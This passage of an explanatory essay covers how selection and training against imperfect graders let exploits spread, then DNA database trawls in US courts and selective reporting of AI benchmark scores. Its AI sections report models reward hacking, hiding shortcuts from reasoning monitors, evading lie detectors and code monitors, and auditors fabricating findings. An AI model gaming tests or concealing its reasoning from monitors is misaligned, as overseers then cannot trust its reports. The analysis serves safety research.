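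| 40 | 60% | 40% | almost 100% | 94% |
| 60 | 15% | 85% | almost 100% | 98% |

The first two rounds succeed in making nearly all the programs correct. But they also remove the ordinary mistakes, so most of the remaining wrong programs are exploits, and f rises from 1.1% to 92%. After that, exploits slowly gain on the correct programs, because exploits always pass and correct programs pass 90% of the time. From the 44th round, exploits outnumber correct programs. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see it improve steadily throughout.

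Training can also change the true-pass rate t. If the tests always reject the same kind of correct program, such as one with an unusual output format, training removes programs of that kind and t rises to 100%. Exploits then no longer pass more often than correct programs, and their share stops growing at about 1.1%.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general formula for this process, which turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is visible in the output, it reads:

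change in the trait's average level = covariance of ω and s

Here s measures how much of the trait an output has, and ω is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. In the first round above, s is 1 for an exploit and 0 for anything else, and training makes each exploit about ten times as likely, so the average of ω × s is 1.0%. The average of ω is 1 and the average of s is 0.1%. Subtracting their product from 1.0% gives 0.9 percentage points, the rise in the table.

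A trait can spread in this way even if the reward does not target it. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a hint, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the experiment. They then measured how much wrong hints swayed the model's answers, and the formula closely matched how this influence changed during training. The formula needs the model's probabilities after each update, so it can explain a change but not forecast it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

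The formula also implies that a trait that never appears cannot spread. But training involves many attempts, and a single exploit can affect many environments. During one training run for a frontier model, OpenAI found that the agent had discovered two exploits that affected nearly all of its training environments.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compared

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues also trained generators against their graders by reinforcement learning. True quality rose and later fell, as it did under best-of-n, but a different formula fitted best:

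gain in true quality = d(α − β ln d)

where d² is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original generator, and α and β have different values from those for best-of-n.

Best-of-n searches close to the original generator, so the divergence from that generator grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model the last step produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. In its early work, OpenAI could typically reach a divergence of about 10 with reinforcement learning before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to reach the same divergence.

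Reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true quality than best-of-n did, although at first it needed a larger rise in the grader's score to achieve the same quality. Adding a penalty for diverging from the original generator affected true quality in much the same way as stopping training early.

Training against the grader differs most from best-of-n selection for rare exploits, because best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the original model, while training has no such limit.

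### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to monitor that reasoning for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a rare measurement of how training can weaken this check. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

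For a monitor that catches every shortcut the model mentions and never raises a false alarm, f is the share of shortcuts that go unmentioned. With such a monitor, clean reasoning would have had a likelihood ratio of about 9 in favour of an honest solution at the start of training, and less than 3 at the end. If the 26% figure reflects the number of shortcuts, the model was also taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end as at the start.

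In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But leaving the reasoning alone does not guarantee it is honest. In experiments on open models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that a penalty for diverging from the original model led to models that cheated while their reasoning described solving the task properly.

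Accidentally showing graders a little of a model's reasoning during training may do no measurable harm. OpenAI discovered that this had happened with several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, but found no clear loss in how well monitors could use their reasoning. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agrees but considers the evidence only moderately strong. The affected grader handled 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model had mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those attempts and lost reward for it, it could have learned to leave out such remarks without changing its overall monitoring score.

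Not all heavily trained models cheat at every opportunity. In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan tested how often models' agents exploited flaws in their tasks. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). A developer has to measure how far a generator has adapted to exploit its graders.

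### Choosing a trained model by audit

The candidates can also be whole models. Before releasing a model, a developer may run an alignment audit, a set of tests for unwanted behaviour such as deception. Suppose 80% of training runs produce an acceptable model, and the audit passes 95% of acceptable models and 30% of unacceptable ones. The developer trains one model after another, discards those that fail, and releases the first that passes.

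Out of 100 runs, 76 acceptable models and 6 unacceptable ones would pass on average, so a model that passes has a 93% chance (76/82) of being acceptable. The number of earlier failures does not change this probability if the runs are independent and the developer knows these rates.

Suppose the developer also uses the audit as a training signal. If this teaches unacceptable models to pass 90% of the time but does not make acceptable ones more common, 18 unacceptable models pass instead of 6. A model that passes then has a 76/94, or 81%, chance of being acceptable, hardly better than the 80% without any audit.

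| Use of the audit | Acceptable runs | Unacceptable models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 80% | 30% | 93% |
| Training and selection, no gain in alignment | 80% | 90% | 81% |
| Training and selection, large gain in alignment | 95% | 90% | 95% |

The last row shows how training on the audit could still be the better choice. In this example, the training would have to raise the share of acceptable runs from 80% to more than about 92%. Passing the audit would then provide almost no evidence that a run is acceptable, and the developer's confidence would depend on knowing that the training works.

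The 93% figure depends on the runs being independent, but successive runs often share a recipe. Suppose the recipe is equally likely to be one that always produces an acceptable model or one that does so 60% of the time. The average is still 80%, but a model that passes after one failure has only an 86% chance of being acceptable, and one that passes after three failures has an 83% chance.

Developers may also use the audit's findings to change the recipe before they try again. Over many attempts, this becomes a slow form of training against the audit, even if no model ever receives the audit score as a reward. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, treats choosing a successor to an AI system as a separate statistical problem. Lu's conditions include a limit on the total risk of a false selection across the whole series of choices, fresh evaluations, and an allowance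 for differences between the tests and real use. The data used to choose successors cannot also certify the AI judge that scored them.

### Arguments about training on the audit

One argument for using the audit in training is that developers already do something similar. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that today's alignment training optimises imperfect measures, such as a judge's opinion of an answer, and argues that this has worked fairly well. There is also some direct evidence that such training can improve behaviour beyond what is measured. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded an open model for traits such as truthfulness, and it improved on alignment tests not used in training. This replicated an OpenAI result, but the effects on other models were much weaker.

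The main argument against training against the grader is that the remaining failures will be the ones the audit misses. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* starts from a simple model in which training eliminates everything the monitor would catch and does nothing else. In the audit example, 80 of 100 runs are acceptable, 14 are unacceptable in ways the audit detects, and 6 are unacceptable in ways it misses. (This ignores the few acceptable models that fail the audit.) Eliminating the 14 raises the share of acceptable models from 80% to 93% and the share of undetected failures from 6% to 7%.

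Discarding the 14 failed models would give the same result. Training is therefore better than discarding only if it makes more than 93% of those 14 acceptable, instead of teaching them to escape detection. The threshold is lower when acceptable runs are rare. If only 10% of runs were acceptable and the audit caught 90% of the rest, training would have to fix only about 53% of the detectable failures. Discarding would also cost more, because the developer would need about five runs per pass.

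Training seems to fix more failures when the detector is stronger. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes experiments by the research organisation FAR in which the training data favoured lies that a lie detector missed. Models learned to evade a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and they lied more than 85% of the time. When the detector caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. A strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model also worked. In an Anthropic experiment, a model learned to get hidden flaws past a monitor that read its code and past one that read its reasoning, but training against both at once did not teach it to reason its way past them.

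A developer could instead delete the bad outputs and train on the rest, but Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that this often works poorly. For two unwanted traits, including a tendency to blackmail in a contrived scenario, they found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the responses removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not.

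### What a held-back audit preserves

A developer with several audits can train on some and save the others for the final check. Suppose the developer trains on one audit and holds back a second, which also passes 95% of acceptable models and 30% of unacceptable ones. If 80% of runs still produce acceptable models and training does not help unacceptable models pass the second audit, a model that passes it still has a 93% chance of being acceptable. If training raises the second audit's false-pass rate to 60%, that chance falls to 86%.

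The held-back audit therefore needs different weaknesses from the grader used in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a suggestion from the researcher Neel Nanda that a developer could train against a fixed probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, and then build a new probe for the final check. Nanda is more worried about rebuilding the probe repeatedly during training, because that could produce a model whose internal activity no such probe can read.

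Keeping an audit out of training is difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can accidentally apply training pressure to many properties they meant to exclude, and that their evaluations may then be badly misleading. For three Anthropic models, graders had access to the model's written reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

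An audit can also lose value without a leak if the model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced alignment evaluation results. Training might also teach a model to seek any grader's approval, which could make it look for weaknesses in a new audit too. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for this tendency, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not replicate their result with the open model Olmo 3.

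A developer can check a held-back audit on models with known hidden faults, just as they would check a unit test on programs known to be wrong. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, cite one such check, AuditBench, in which the auditing systems that developers use largely failed on models hardened against them. An audit's false-pass rate on ordinary faulty models may therefore be far lower than its rate on models that have adapted to it.

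Rosu and Wang found that AI auditors can also adapt to their own graders. When they trained an auditor with simple rewards, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rewarding the better of two investigations worked well, but false alarms stayed rare only when the training included models with nothing for the auditor to uncover.

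## Reporting a result found by searching

People who act on a selected result usually have not seen how it was selected. A juror hears about one matching profile, and a user receives one program. To judge the result, they need to know how strong the evidence is and how plausible the result was before the test. US courts have let juries hear p, which measures the strength of the DNA evidence, after a trawl, but have paid less attention to whether jurors know how plausible the match was beforehand.

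### Trawls in US courts

In June 1999, police in Washington, DC, found Dennis Dolinger stabbed to death in his basement. Many of the bloodstains at the scene came from one unknown person. The police arrested a man who had used Dolinger's credit card, but his DNA did not match. Officials in Virginia then compared the unknown profile with 101,905 offender profiles at eight loci and found that it matched Raymond Jenkins's. A fresh sample of his blood matched at all 13 loci that the FBI tested, with a p of 1 in 26 quintillion (26 followed by 18 zeros) in the population group where the profile was most common.

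Jenkins's lawyers argued that scientists disagreed about which of the proposed figures to use, not that any figure was wrong. Local law required general scientific acceptance of a new method. The trial judge agreed with the lawyers and excluded the match, but would have allowed the 1992 committee's approach, which uses only the five loci not used in the search.

The District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *United States v. Jenkins* (2005). It found that the experts agreed on the mathematics and disagreed only about which question mattered most. Relevance is a legal matter, so a trial judge could decide it without waiting for scientists to agree. The prosecution wanted to present p and did not object to presenting np as well.

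The opinion treats p, np and Balding and Donnelly's figure as correct answers to three different questions, but it describes two of the figures loosely. It calls np the chance of finding a match in a particular database, which is roughly right only if the source is not in that database. It describes Balding and Donnelly's figure as the chance that the suspect is the source, but their figure is a likelihood ratio, which gives that chance only when combined with prior odds.

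California's highest court followed the same reasoning in a case about the 1976 rape and murder of Ollie George, a 19-year-old student in Sacramento. Detectives interviewed Dennis Nelson within weeks but could not build a case. A quarter of a century later, a search of about 184,000 profiles matched him, with a p of 1 in 930 sextillion (930 followed by 21 zeros). In *People v. Nelson* (2008), the court reasoned that "the database is not on trial. Only the defendant is," and approved the use of p.

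The choice of figure made little difference in Nelson's case. Multiplying p by 184,000 still gives only 1 in 5 quintillion, and his defence was that he and George had had consensual sex, which would explain the semen. The judges left open the use of np in cases with a larger p. They also wrote that the rarity of a profile shows "how likely it is that someone other than defendant was the source". This is the prosecutor's fallacy, though the error matters little when p is that small.

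It can do much more harm in a case like *People v. Puckett*, which went to trial in San Francisco a few months before the *Nelson* decision. The victim, Diana Sylvester, had died in 1972. According to Washington Monthly's *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010), the old sample gave clear results at only five and a half loci. A database search required seven, so the laboratory added inconclusive readings at two more, one of which had three possible interpretations. A search of 338,000 profiles then matched John Puckett. The jury heard that p was 1 in 1.1 million.

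For that search, np is 31%. The judge called this figure "essentially irrelevant" and barred the defence from mentioning it or the search. The jury convicted Puckett.

Washington Monthly describes the one in three as the actual chance of a false match, which is also a mistake. If the source was not in the database, the chance of at least one coincidental match was about 26%, slightly less than np. Neither number is the chance that Puckett was not the source.

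In *People v. Turner* (2020), the California Supreme Court reaffirmed *Nelson* and added that defendants may offer np, particularly if the database is very large. A trial judge may still exclude np if it would confuse the jury or take too much time. The court found no published decision that had kept p out of a trawl case, and it quoted a Massachusetts court's argument that excluding p would defeat the purpose of offender databases, because prosecutors could never use a match that came from one.

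### What laboratories report

Prosecution experts in *Jenkins* testified that most, if not all, US laboratories reported p together with either np or a note saying that a search had taken place and how large the database was. Recent guidance covers the comparison between two profiles more fully than the search that led to it.

The Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods, or SWGDAM, brings together forensic scientists and recommends standards to the FBI. SWGDAM's *Guidelines for Reporting Likelihood Ratios* (2025) tell laboratories to report the likelihood ratio as a number, to disclose which calculation they used and to keep every calculated value on file. A laboratory that gives one value for several population groups should generally choose the lowest. It may add a verbal label:

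| Likelihood ratio | Label |
|---|---|
| 2 to under 100 | Limited support |
| 100 to under 10,000 | Moderate support |
| 10,000 to under 1 million | Strong support |
| 1 million or more | Very strong support |

The guidelines expressly exclude likelihood ratios calculated for database searches. They cover direct comparisons, which seem to include testing a fresh sample from a suspect found through a search.

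For the Puckett match, 1/p is 1.1 million, which is labelled very strong support for the hypothesis that Puckett was the source. The value of 1/(np) is only about 3, which is labelled limited support for the hypothesis that the source was in the database. A jury that heard only one of these labels could easily mistake it for the strength of the whole case.

OSAC, a US body that develops forensic standards, offers sample wording for laboratory reports in its *Human Forensic DNA Reporting Appendix Exemplar* (2025). One sample warns that p alone is not enough to identify the source of the DNA, and that the reader must combine it with the other evidence. Another lists the records of database matches among the documents available on request, so a defence lawyer relying on that wording alone would have to know to ask for them.

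### Which figure to give a jury

The case for reporting p is that it describes the evidence against the defendant regardless of how the police found him. But a jury that hears p and nothing about the search may assume that the police had some other reason to test him, and so start from prior odds that are too high.

The np rule guards against overconfidence, but jurors will probably apply its figure to the defendant, for whom it is the wrong likelihood ratio. The rule also fails for large databases. If investigators searched today's roughly 20 million US offender records for the profile in Puckett's case, np would be about 18, which is too large to be a probability.

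Giving both figures is more open, and the FBI's DNA Advisory Board read the 1996 committee's recommendation as calling for both. But jurors in Puckett's case would have heard "1 in 1.1 million" and "1 in 3" with no way to combine them. They might have settled on a figure in between, which would not be the right answer to either question.

An expert could instead show how the conclusion depends on the prior odds. For Puckett's match, ignoring relatives and laboratory error, the results are:

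| Other possible sources, each as likely as Puckett before the DNA test | Chance that Puckett was the source |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 92% |
| 1 million | 52% |
| 10 million | 10% |

Other evidence moves the case up or down this table. Three women testified that Puckett had sexually assaulted them in the 1970s, using a knife or an ice pick. If a juror thought this made him 100 times as likely a culprit as the average man, then a million other men would count as only 10,000, and the chance would rise from 52% to 99%.

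Evidence against someone else has the opposite effect. The original lead suspect, Robert Baker, had escaped from a mental hospital and fitted a witness's description. He had forced himself on a woman four blocks away two weeks earlier, and police found blood of Sylvester's type on a parking ticket in his van. Nobody compared his DNA with the crime sample, and the judge did not let the jury hear about him. A juror who thought, before the DNA test, that Baker was as likely to be the culprit as a million men like Puckett combined would have had to add a million to the number in the left-hand column, which could matter far more than the choice between p and np.

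This supports Donnelly and Friedman's view that many trawl cases are weak because the other evidence is weak, not because the search has damaged the DNA evidence. They would leave that weakness to ordinary argument before the jury, with no special rule for the DNA. They also want courts to make experts answer the court's question instead of the one scientists usually ask. Other evidence can be decisive, as a coincidental match in Chicago shows. In 2004, detectives investigating a series of burglaries matched skin cells at six loci to a woman in the Illinois database, but she had been in jail at the time.

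The main objection to a table of priors is that jurors may not understand it. The intermediate court in *Nelson* criticised Bayesian figures as confusing, hard to explain to a jury and possibly misleading. A finished table at least spares jurors the calculation, but they still have to choose a row, and they need arguments from both sides about which one fits the evidence.

Prosecutors have another reason not to mention a search, because a profile in an offender database suggests a criminal record. That concern mattered little in Puckett's trial, since the jury heard about his earlier crimes anyway. In other cases, an expert could give the number of people compared without naming the database. The best report would give p, say that a search was made and how large it was, and include a table of priors. An expert who also gave np would need to explain that it applies to a database that doesn't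 contain the source.

### Unreported attempts in AI results

In *Turner*, the California Supreme Court quoted a comparison from Kaye's *Rounding Up the Usual Suspects* (2008) between a database trawl and a drug company that runs 20 clinical trials and reports only the one that succeeded. The 19 omitted results contradict the company's claim that the drug works. In a trawl, the omitted results are the people who did not match, and these are consistent with the claim that the defendant is the source. Whether omitting the other results is misleading therefore depends on what they would show.

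By that test, an AI developer who reports only the best of many benchmark scores is in the drug company's position. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 100 questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 50%. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 59% because of the optimizer's curse.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Some companies could test several variants privately and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants had scores with a random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high.

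Selection can also be part of the product. *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) reports two scores for Claude Opus 4 on a set of real software repairs. The model solved 72.5% in the standard test. The score rose to 79.4% when Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the visible tests and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. A customer who makes one attempt should expect the lower score. Customers also need to know the number of attempts to work out what the higher score would cost them.

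A third score, coverage, counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. These scores can differ widely for the same model, so readers can learn little from a headline figure unless they know how it was calculated.

When a search produces a discovery such as a valid proof, the failed attempts have no bearing on whether the theorem is true, but they do matter to a claim about how reliably the system finds proofs. The team that tried Aletheia on Erdős's problems disclosed all 700 attempts. Readers could not have worked out how often the system fails from the 13 successes alone.

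A program that has passed imperfect tests needs the fullest report, because the failed attempts also lower the chance that it is correct.

### A sample report for one selected program

A report on a selected program should say when the search stopped. The record in *Nelson* did not show whether the search had covered the whole database or ended at the first match, so nobody could tell how many people it had excluded. The developer should also choose the second check before seeing any results. Probably?'s *The value of cold-hits in DNA identification (2)*, a post on a statistics blog, similarly objects that the 1992 committee's rule would let an analyst try several ways of dividing the loci between the search and the trial.

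All the figures in this example are invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidates drawn | 20, a number fixed in advance. The developer made no other attempts at this task. |
| Passes | 1. The unit tests rejected the other 19. |
| Selection rule | Submit a program that passes, at random if there are several. |
| True-pass rate, t | 90%, measured on correct programs for 300 similar tasks. |
| False-pass rate, f | 1% on average, and between 0.5% and 2% on nearly all tasks. The developer ran the tests on 30,000 wrong programs, 100 for each of the 300 tasks, and 300 passed. |
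| Tasks with useless tests | None in the trial, so at most 1% of similar tasks (95% limit). The 19 rejections make it very unlikely that this is one. |
| Training | The trial used the current generator, which has had no training on these tests. |
| Share correct, b | 20% on about half of similar tasks (plausible range 40% to 60% of tasks) and practically zero on the rest. |
| Chance of being correct after the unit tests | 29% (range 12% to 55%). |
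| Second check | An AI judge from another developer, chosen in advance and unaware of the test results, accepted the program. |
| Independence of the second check | Not assumed. The judge accepted 20% of the 300 wrong programs that had passed the unit tests, and 90% of correct programs that had passed. Its likelihood ratio is 4.5 (range 3 to 6). |
| Chance of being correct after both checks | 65% (range 29% to 88%). |
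| Not checked | Whether the written request describes what the user wants. |

After the unit tests, the odds that the program is correct are about 0.41 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 4.5 gives 1.84 to 1, a probability of 65%. The low end of the range uses the least favourable values of f, b and the second likelihood ratio, and the high end uses the most favourable. The range reflects plausible assumptions and is not a 95% confidence interval.

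If the developer had left out the 19 failures and described the program as a single attempt that passed both checks, a reader using the same error rates would have put the chance at 98%.
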